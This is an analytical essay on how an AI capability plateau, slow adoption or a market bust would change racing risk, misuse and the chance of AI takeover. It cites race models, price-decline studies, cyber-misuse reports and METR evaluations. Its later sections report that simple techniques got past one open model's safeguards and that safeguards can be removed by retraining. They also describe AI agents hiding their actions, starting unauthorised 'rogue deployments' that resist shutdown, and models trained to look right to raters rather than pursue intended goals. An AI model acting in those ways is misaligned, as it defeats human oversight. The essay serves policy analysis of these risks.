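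Adding teams to a race can occasionally lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely when there are more teams. With *µ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

The model leaves out a good deal. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, a reader pointed out that some safety work helps a team win, since an AI has to behave properly to be useful, and suggested adding a government regulator. The model also has a single finish line, after which nobody else's choices matter. Its percentages are not estimates of the real risk, but the model is useful for working out whether a slowdown raises or lowers that risk.

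### A plateau brings the rivals closer together

If the best systems stop improving, followers catch up. In the model, this adds serious contenders and shrinks the leader's margin. With enmity at 1, a leader whose margin falls from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers its safety level from 0.6 to 0.1.

Racing at the frontier should ease during a capability plateau. Nobody knows how to make the next breakthrough, and a company can't reach it sooner by skipping tests on a model no more capable than the last one. The danger comes when the plateau ends. If a new method restarted progress and rivals learned of it quickly, a dozen developers might start almost level, where three or four had led before.

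In the meantime, companies would compete on price, features and release speed. They would still be tempted to cut testing, but people would have had time to study what the systems could do.

AI companies would also compete for military customers. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute, expects AI companies in financial trouble to turn from consumers to defence and national security contracts, which could mean working on autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis instead of chatbots. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2025. The comment treats a plateau as one cause of the financial trouble. It was wrong to say in December 2025 that language models were already reaching one, but its reasoning about where companies would look for money doesn't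 depend on that claim.

Military competition would involve governments more directly. *AI race*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a race between national governments could increase global instability and make war between great powers more likely. Even if frontier AI stopped improving, armies could compete to deploy existing systems before testing them properly in combat conditions.

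### Slow adoption raises the cost of losing

Slow adoption need not force any developer out of the technical race or change the gap between the leaders, but it may change enmity. In the model, enmity is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds, and it doesn't require ill will. A company with patient owners might do well as the runner-up, but one with heavy debts and flat revenue may survive only if it can persuade investors that it will be first.

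If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 in the five-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 45% to 67% when every team knows the capability of all five. A company under this pressure might also release products early to bring in revenue. It might give an AI agent more freedom than its testing justified, because customers will pay more for an agent that needs less supervision.

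Cautious customers do give developers some reason to take precautions. If an insurer rejects a tool because it invents policy clauses, the developer has a commercial reason to make it more reliable. But customers are much less likely to pay for precautions whose results they can't see, such as research into whether an unreleased model has hidden goals, and a developer can drop that kind of work without losing a sale.

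### A bust removes teams, but perhaps not the right ones

In the table, going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42% when everyone knows everyone's capability. But a real bust would remove the teams that ran out of money first, rather than teams at random, so its effect on safety would depend on where those teams stood in the race.

Suppose three teams have capabilities of 2.0, 1.4 and 1.3, with enmity at 1. The leader's margin is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If the third team goes bankrupt, the chance stays at 40%. If the second does, the margin widens to 0.7 and the chance falls to 30%. But if the second and third teams merge, and their combined chips and researchers bring them up to 1.9, the margin shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%, even though fewer teams are racing.

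A merger that includes the leader would have the opposite effect, so whether consolidation helps depends on who merges. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects to reduce enmity.

Mergers look likely in a bust. In replies to *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a forum post from when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, one reader expected technology companies that wanted an AI team to buy failed AI companies, with Microsoft perhaps absorbing OpenAI. Another noted that Google has enormous funds of its own, and that Microsoft could rescue OpenAI and Amazon could rescue Anthropic, the developers they back. Failures could still come suddenly, because venture investors often pay in instalments and can stop if they lose confidence.

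Another concern in the post was the computing power left over after a bust. Cheap chips would help any remaining research teams, and researchers who no longer had to ship products might look for new designs. A bust could therefore remove some large competitors while making it easier for small ones to enter.

Safety teams would be vulnerable too. Chatham House expects layoffs of highly skilled staff, and a company short of cash has reason to keep the people who build products and lay off others. Safety jobs aren't guaranteed in a boom either. OpenAI closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, while investors were still eager to fund the company.

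### Would governments rescue AI companies?

A government could keep a bust from removing any company from the race by buying new shares in those in trouble, which would be a rescue whatever officials called it. The US government has considered something close to this, though at first as a way for the public to share in the industry's success. In June 2026 President Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans shares in firms such as OpenAI (Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but had no legal mechanism for the new plan. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic before the crash, Trump told TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

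Officials have disagreed about the danger to the economy. According to Raw Story's *Trump continues pushing for AI despite report warning of its dire risks* (2026), a leaked internal Treasury report warned that AI firms posed a "significant risk" to the whole economic system. Ruberry (2026) reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the possibility of systemic risk on October 21, as technology shares were falling. Bessent's view implies that the government won't need to rescue anyone, but it isn't a promise to refuse a rescue.

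OpenAI has given reason to think it wants government help. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a letter from the political committee The People United, states that OpenAI's finance chief publicly urged a federal "backstop" for data-centre debt. It adds that the company asked the White House for tax credits and loans and offered the government a multibillion-dollar stake in itself. The committee is campaigning against a rescue, so it has chosen examples that suit its case. Healthy industries also often ask for tax credits.

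Opponents of a bailout began organising well before the crash. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urged policymakers to prepare to refuse one. In August, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that Democrats could build a lasting majority if the AI industry collapsed and they refused to rescue its leaders. On November 20, the Revolving Door Project asked Democrats to rule out public money under any circumstances, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). Hauser is the contact on that release, so the last two appeals come from much the same people.

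The most detailed proposal is a draft House resolution by the Democratic congressman Greg Casar. Casar (2026) would have the House oppose emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, debt guarantees and direct investment for insolvent AI firms, and for financial firms in trouble because of AI. These AI firms would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and help would go to Americans harmed by a crash. But the resolution would only express an opinion, so the Federal Reserve could still decide to intervene if a large lender were about to fail.

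Casar's own figures show why a government might feel it had to intervene. Ten or fewer AI-related firms were together worth over $27 trillion, more than 80% of a year's US output. A large fall in their value would hurt pension funds and households with no other connection to AI.

The resolution also calls for bankruptcies to promote competition and avoid further concentration in technology. That aim is reasonable for prices and political power, but Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually make a race more dangerous. A bankruptcy judge who sold a failed developer to a new entrant would help competition but also keep another contender in the race. A government rescue would do the same at public expense. It might give officials the power to insist on safety tests, although a government that owned shares would lose money if it slowed the company down.

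### Would an American bust help China?

Chatham House argues that a US bust would help China in the long run. American companies would raise prices and focus on wealthy customers and government contracts. Chinese developers, which have both state and private funding and offer cheap open models, would take the markets they left, especially in developing countries. Once a country has built Chinese AI into its infrastructure, switching becomes expensive, so Chinese systems could become the standard across much of the world.

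This is mainly a prediction about adoption. To lead at the frontier, China would also need computing power, and it has much less than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which Huawei chips would fill the buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

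Data centres can differ for local reasons, so total chip production is a better comparison, and it shows a wider gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. If Nvidia's output stopped growing and Huawei's doubled every year, Huawei would still need more than four and a half years to catch up. Memory is one obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

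Besides using domestic chips, Chinese developers rent remote access to foreign ones. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this access at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the Horinger site, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

That forecast came out three weeks before the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the practice. Under a rule in force since November 19, data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil need a licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users, according to Parekh, who cites The Information. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which had trained its Kimi K3 model largely on chips abroad, has dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. Nvidia announced two days before the rule took effect that it was halting all sales to China.

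Chinese models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from the hardware. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated the American lead at three to six months. They thought it could grow to nine months if US developers stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. Chinese progress therefore depends partly on American progress. If a bust slowed the American frontier, Chinese developers would have a smaller gap to close but also less to copy.

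Chatham House's case is stronger for market share than for frontier capability. China could become the main supplier of everyday AI in dozens of countries while American companies kept the most capable systems. Chatham House's claim that Chinese funding is better insulated looks weaker since the 40% fall in China's STAR50 index, although state money could still keep companies running.

In the race model, the leading developer can take more precautions when it has a long lead over the developer in second place. That developer is American, not Chinese, so a long lead over China doesn't help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If both companies survived a US bust, neither would have much room to slow down, however far behind Huawei was.

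### Would a crash discredit the warnings?

Governments could require precautions that companies wouldn't take by themselves, but are less likely to do so if they think a fall in share prices means powerful AI isn't coming.

In an essay on bubble politics, Leicht predicted that after a crash, politicians would look back at what advanced AI policy experts had told them and conclude that the experts had been wrong. These experts earned their reputation by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than others expected, but many supported their case with investment figures as well as test results, because both were impressive. Leicht thought safety laws aimed at catastrophes would lose credibility too, since the case for them often depends on believing in fast progress and neither US party reliably supports them.

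Leicht also expected groups that had lost earlier political fights, such as environmentalists, copyright holders and unions, to treat a crash as proof that the government had fallen for hype. Populists in both parties would then find it easier to attack AI and to ignore informed arguments about its risks. Leicht advised people associated with bold forecasts to keep quiet for a while after a crash. They could accurately say that they had predicted technical progress and not share prices, but saying so in public would remind everyone of their earlier claims.

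A crash could also weaken safety groups financially. Donors who hold AI shares would have less to give just when politicians had stopped listening, and groups that had cut projects would be slower to respond when interest returned. Some delay in AI progress might make up for part of this damage, but a crash can do the damage without delaying progress much.

The reaction to GPT-5 in 2025 was a small test of Leicht's prediction. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of a report by the journalist Garrison Lovely for MIT Technology Review, quotes both. The remarks show that people with power over AI policy were ready to draw the conclusion Leicht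 feared, though neither a disappointing product nor talk of a bubble could prove either claim.

Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most said their estimates of when dangerous AI would arrive had moved slightly later. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish told Lovely, "Thank God we have more time". The interviewees saw talk of a bubble as a minor setback and still wanted stronger regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that if AGI were possible any time in the next 30 years, many people should be working on the problem now.

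Russell and Toner are right that a distant danger can deserve attention, since safety research and international agreements take years. This defence is harder to use in politics, where an official with a crowded agenda can reasonably ask why a problem 20 years away should come first. Advocates who had stressed short timelines to get attention were also badly placed to say afterwards that timelines didn't matter much.

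Delaying a safety law because the boom seems to be over could be a serious mistake. If a legislature waits two years, and the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, AI will be able to complete tasks eleven times as long by the time the law passes. If the boom really is over, passing the law on time would mean some paperwork and perhaps the loss of a few useful products. Legislators could reduce the risk of a mistaken delay by tying a developer's duties to what its models can do in tests, which a fall in share prices doesn't change.

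### The case for acting during a crash

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* takes nearly the opposite view of the opportunity for regulation. It agrees that people will ridicule warnings about powerful AI when scepticism is at its height. But it argues that developers will also be short of money, their executives will be distracted, and journalists who once admired the companies will become hostile. Campaigners could then win restrictions that a rich and popular industry would have blocked.

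The author thinks they would need a broader movement that includes artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, some religious groups and families harmed by deepfakes. The alternative is to wait for an accident serious enough to change minds. By then many people might have died, and AI might be capable enough for its makers to attract new money and political support, supposedly to build safer versions.

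One reader doubted that the public would be outraged, arguing that investors would lose money but are used to failed bets, and that people would go on using AI under whichever brand survived. Another complained that the post didn't explain what anyone should do with the opportunity, and the author promised a plan in a later post.

A weak industry is easier to regulate, but the groups campaigning for regulation may not want the rules that would reduce catastrophic risk. Artists who want payment for training data and towns that want to stop a data centre have no particular reason to care how developers test unreleased models, so their campaigns could win major concessions without changing those tests.

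### What happened in late 2026

The autumn crash was a poor test of whether falling shares discredit warnings about fast progress. The Riemann proof came out on the day Nvidia's shares fell 14%, so it was much harder to argue that AI had stalled than it had been in August 2025. A crash without such results might go more as Leicht expected.

Leicht's forecast of a populist turn has been more accurate, though events happened in a different order. Voters backed limits on data centres two days before the large falls of November 5, so the crash can't have caused the vote. The campaign against bailouts also began before the crash and continued through it.

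Chatham House had suggested that a bust might lead Washington to tighten export controls, and Washington tightened them in November. The crash could have caused this but probably didn't, because the US was already tightening its controls and renting chips abroad was a known way around them. The Commerce Department announced the rule on November 16, while Jensen Huang was out of his job at Nvidia, and kept it after he returned. This fits the idea that governments find it easier to act against a company in trouble, though officials might have issued the same rule if Nvidia had been healthy.

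None of these measures deals directly with racing. Limits on data centres slow the growth of computing power, the new licences hold back Chinese rivals, and a refusal of bailouts would let weak companies fail. Casar's resolution lists many reasons involving debt, electricity bills and the 2008 financial crisis, but none involving misuse or AI takeover. An American developer that already has enough chips could comply with all of these measures and still release its next model without adequate tests.

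## Misuse under each slowdown

To misuse AI, a person needs a model capable enough for the harm they intend, a way to use it, and enough money to pay for the work. They don't need the model to be popular or its developer to make a profit. If one user in a million wanted to do serious harm, a model with 50 million users would have 50 such users, and losing half its users would still leave about 25.

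People who want to misuse a capable model can pay for a closed one, which runs on its developer's servers, and try to get past the safeguards. They can also download an open-weight model, train one themselves or steal a developer's weights, though theft is realistic mainly for states and well-organised groups. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), downloading worries safety advocates most because nobody can screen requests to a downloaded copy or cut off its users, whereas Anthropic can do both with its closed models.

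### How dangerous abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens as AI gets cheaper to train. If a developer spends *i* dollars on compute, its model's performance is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where *f_h* converts dollars into compute and *f_a* converts compute into performance. Better chips improve the first conversion and better algorithms improve the second. The same budget therefore buys a more capable model each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. In 2017, training a program to classify the pictures in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5.

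Leading developers spend the most, so they usually reach a new ability first, whether it is useful or dangerous. Smaller companies reach it later, and eventually individuals do too. By then the leaders normally have something better, unless performance has hit a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer gives much advantage. At such a ceiling, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up.

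Suppose leading developers have just reached a dangerous ability, A, and one harmful task that uses it costs $1 million. That cost falls tenfold each year. If progress continues, they will reach a more dangerous ability, B, in a year, and a task that uses B will also cost $1 million at first.

| Years from now | Cost of A | Cost of B if progress continues | Cost of B during a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
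| 0 | $1 million | Nobody has it | Nobody has it |
| 1 | $100,000 | $1 million | Nobody has it |
| 2 | $10,000 | $100,000 | Nobody has it |
| 3 | $1,000 | $10,000 | Nobody has it |

The plateau prevents anyone from getting B. But a task that only a rich organisation could afford at the start becomes affordable to anyone with $50,000 after about 16 months, and to anyone with $10,000 after two years.

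### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

The tenfold rate is a round number within the range of current estimates. Roodman's report for Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing.

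Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that prices on the OpenRouter marketplace, adjusted for models' capability and speed, fell by 71% a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year.

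| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in price | Cost of a $1 million task after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13-fold | $5,900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark score among the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | $10,000–40,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted prices on OpenRouter | 3.4-fold | $84,000 |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted list prices across the market | 2.1-fold | $230,000 |

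The two larger estimates follow whichever models offer the best value, while the two smaller ones describe the wider market. The larger estimates better fit a person who wants one job done as cheaply as possible and doesn't care which company's model does it. But Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models produce so much more text. Gundlach and colleagues counted that extra text and still found a steep price decline among the best-value models.

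None of these studies measured the cost of doing harm. A cheap model may match an expensive one on exam questions but be much worse at a long, messy job. The price estimates also depend on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu dropped benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated yearly price change shifted by two-thirds of its original size.

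A new ability may also get cheaper quickly at first and more slowly later. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. The cost of running the newest models, however, rose three- to eighteenfold a year. High prices therefore give some protection against misuse when an ability is new, but that protection may not last long.

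### What a plateau would change

If AI capability had stopped rising in December 2026, cheaper models could still have gained the skills that GPT-6 Astra used to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Something similar had already happened that year. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind.

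In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models in the same tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells closed models. But a US government centre that evaluates AI models also rated GLM-5.3 highly for cyber ability, in its own assessment published twelve days earlier.

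The access effect might slow during a plateau, depending on what caused the plateau. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in cost to better algorithms, and the rest to better chips and stronger competition. If researchers had run out of ideas for making models cheaper as well as better, costs would fall only by that remainder, roughly 1.7- to 3.3-fold a year. The $1 million task would then cost between $90,000 and $360,000 after two years. Even that pace might not last, because competition can't push prices below costs for long. If developers could still find savings, though, they would have a strong reason to look for them, since price would be one of the few ways left to compete.

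A plateau would give defenders time, which is valuable where a fix is permanent. A model of fixed ability can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program. If defenders use it first and repair what it finds, attackers with an equally good model will find few flaws left. If models keep improving, each new one may find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders have to search and repair again.

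Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start by limiting Mythos Preview to trusted organisations through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the project uncovered more than 10,000 flaws in important software. During a long plateau, defenders would gradually lose such a lead as attackers' models caught up with theirs. Pilz and colleagues point out that large developers could still run more copies of a model, or run them faster.

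Extra time and copies help defenders much less where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may be such a field, because even a very good model may not find a treatment for something harmful that a weaker model helped to design. A new medicine also takes far longer to deliver than a software fix, which a company can send out overnight.

Governments would also find misuse harder to control. While only a few companies have a dangerous ability, officials can require those companies to test for and restrict it. After several years of a plateau, officials might have to supervise dozens of developers in many countries, as well as anyone who had downloaded a model. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to use the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to others. A plateau lengthens that period for existing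 abilities only if it also slows the fall in costs.

### Slow institutions and quick attackers

Slow adoption can favour attackers because it doesn't affect all users of AI equally. A criminal group of five people can start using a new model on the day it comes out. A hospital may take years, for the same reasons that most organisations adopt AI slowly, and its old software stays exposed in the meantime.

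The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* in November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were adapting software meant for authorised security testing and running it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

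The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. They were also easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. These findings fit the access effect well, since more people could use existing abilities cheaply and at scale against organisations that had put off basic repairs.

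David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Even a company that wanted to adopt them immediately would have to wait for better products, so slow institutions are only part of the reason defenders lag.

There is less evidence that the damage has grown. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 3 that companies were finding far more flaws in their software, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. In early October, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) linked to Epoch AI data that showed cyber incidents flat since the release of Claude Fable 5, but the data came too early to cover most of the autumn.

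#### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security firm, the ledger listed 37,966 findings on November 2. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

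The ledger overstates the number of dangerous flaws, because people haven't checked most of the findings and some reports are wrong or trivial. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, and its staff had been able to review about 6,000 of them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

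The ledger probably understates the number of fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, took 217 fixes as the programme's total. Less than three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. Even on those figures, about seven in eight flaws had no confirmed patch.

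VulnCheck doubts that the flaws are very useful to attackers. It tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. That is reassuring about flaws that maintainers have had a chance to fix, but less so about the thousands that Anthropic hasn't published, since other people's models may find them too.

This seems to be happening already. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the same flaws if they went unfixed for long, and the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in those eight weeks. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports more frequent rediscovery. From January 2027, the company will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it.

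Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each day of finding a particular flaw independently. The chance of finding it within 90 days is 60%, but within 30 days it is only 26%. A shorter deadline reduces the risk if it makes maintainers work faster. If they can't, attackers will learn from the publication about a flaw that is still open. Anthropic will agree to longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as the software that runs critical infrastructure, so those flaws will stay open longest in some of the places where an attack could do the most harm.

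### Cheap chips and fewer free models after a bust

A bust could make misuse cheaper by leaving a surplus of chips, but the effect might be small. If the cost of a task is already falling tenfold a year, it halves about every three and a half months. A crash that halved the price of renting chips would therefore put attackers about three and a half months ahead, or about seven months ahead at the slower rate that Zhang and colleagues measured.

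In late 2026, companies that rent out chips still had customers waiting, so there was little sign of a chip surplus. Cheap chips would also help people retrain open-weight models to remove their safeguards, but researchers have already found this surprisingly easy.

A bust could also end discounts, since investors in loss-making developers such as OpenAI in effect pay for part of what customers use. Zhang and colleagues found that Google and DeepSeek each raised a low launch price after a model became popular, Google in July 2025 and DeepSeek in August 2026. Both increases came before the crash, so they show that developers withdraw discounts, but not that a bust would make them do so more often.

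Higher prices for closed models would probably not stop many attackers. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models already made up most of the best-value options at low and medium prices. People who use stolen accounts don't pay the list price.

Fewer open-weight releases would matter more. A company that gives its best model away needs to earn money elsewhere, and after a crash it might keep that model for paying customers. Zhang and colleagues found that AI gets cheaper almost entirely because developers release better-value models, since they rarely cut the price of existing ones, so fewer releases would slow the access effect. Open-weight models would also fall further behind the frontier, while developers could still screen how people used closed ones.

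Fewer open model releases may be the main way a bust would reduce misuse, but the evidence is thin. The autumn crash is too recent to show whether developers will release fewer, because they had paid for much of the current generation before share prices fell. Some might release more, to win users from richer rivals, and Chinese developers may have state support. Fewer open models would also have a drawback. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told Newsroom America that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

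Closed models could become less safe in a bust as well. Screening requests and improving safeguards cost money, and a developer close to bankruptcy might cut both. If it failed, its creditors could sell its unreleased models to a buyer with weaker security or a plan to publish them. No developer of a leading model has gone bankrupt, so nobody knows how a court would handle such a sale.

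## AI takeover under each slowdown

In an AI takeover, unlike in misuse, no person would direct the AI systems. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that anyone who tried to stop the systems would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

### What a takeover would require

Most arguments that AI systems could take over assume that they would be capable enough to outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop them, that their goals would conflict with ours, and that they would have access to some means of control, such as computers, money, weapons or people willing to do what they ask.

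To be able to take over, an AI system would have to carry out plans lasting weeks, hide what it was doing, get past computer security and recover when something went wrong. Doing well on exams or proving theorems wouldn't be enough.

The worry about models' goals comes from how developers train them. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. An answer can earn a high rating by being right or by looking right to a hurried rater, and training rewards both equally. Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton regard the method as a temporary fix, because a model that produces answers people like may not be pursuing the goals its developers intended (Field, 2026, in *'Sock puppets'*).

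Other researchers are less worried about AIs' goals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. One of their main disagreements was how well future AIs would treat us, and how much we can infer from current ones mostly seeming nice (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

An AI system can also have access without having control. Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* treats AI systems gaining power and people losing it as separate steps. Money is a kind of power, since it serves almost any purpose, but if an AI agent made money by running a business, a court could still freeze its accounts. A takeover happens only if people lose the ability to do things like that.

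### What each slowdown would remove

If AI capabilities plateaued below the level needed for a takeover, that alone would prevent one, whatever the systems' goals and however much access people gave them. Nobody knows where that level is, but METR has tried to find out how close AI systems are to it. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very robust against attempts to find it and shut it down.

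A plateau that began in March 2026 would probably have prevented a takeover for as long as it lasted. A plateau that began in December 2026 would be less reassuring, because METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

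During a plateau, organisations would keep connecting existing models to their email, payments and machinery, and after ten uneventful years they might have good reason to trust those models. If a new method then restarted progress, more capable successors could inherit all that access at once. But researchers would also have had ten years to study how models of a fixed ability form goals, without new ones arriving every few months.

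Slow adoption limits the access AI systems get through customers, but has little effect on their ability or goals. A bust mainly delays improvements in ability, and perhaps not for long. Leicht argues that developers may already have all the computing power they need for AGI in the pipeline, and that many of their researchers are "missionaries not mercenaries" who would stay even if the money got worse. Existing models would keep whatever goals and access they had.

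### AI at work inside its developers

Slow adoption offers little protection inside AI companies. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else does. Their employer, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes the incentives in its *All Governances Papers*. AI research talent is these companies' scarcest resource, so automating research is extremely valuable. Keeping the system in-house also hides it from competitors and outside oversight. A company might therefore never release its best system.

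Internal use also gives AI access that would be more useful for a takeover. An insurer's chatbot can read claims and draft letters, while an agent that does research for its own developer may need to edit training code, start jobs on thousands of chips and help build the next model. If the agent's goals conflicted with the developer's, it could do much more harm with this access than with the chatbot's.

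METR's assessment of Anthropic gives the best evidence of how much research AI now does. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain why Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But their estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1- to 2.9-fold depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4-fold when they included other companies' models.

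In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. If training compute doesn't grow faster, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally in finding those improvements, and experimental compute doesn't grow faster either, the amount of work has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at twelve.

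The calculation depends heavily on its starting estimate. With an acceleration of 1.4-fold instead of twofold, the same method gives about a threefold increase in researchers' speed, before allowing for harder ideas. Even that would be a large effect at a company whose staff had used such tools seriously for less than two years. Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, and Cotra thinks it already has.

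### Capability without power

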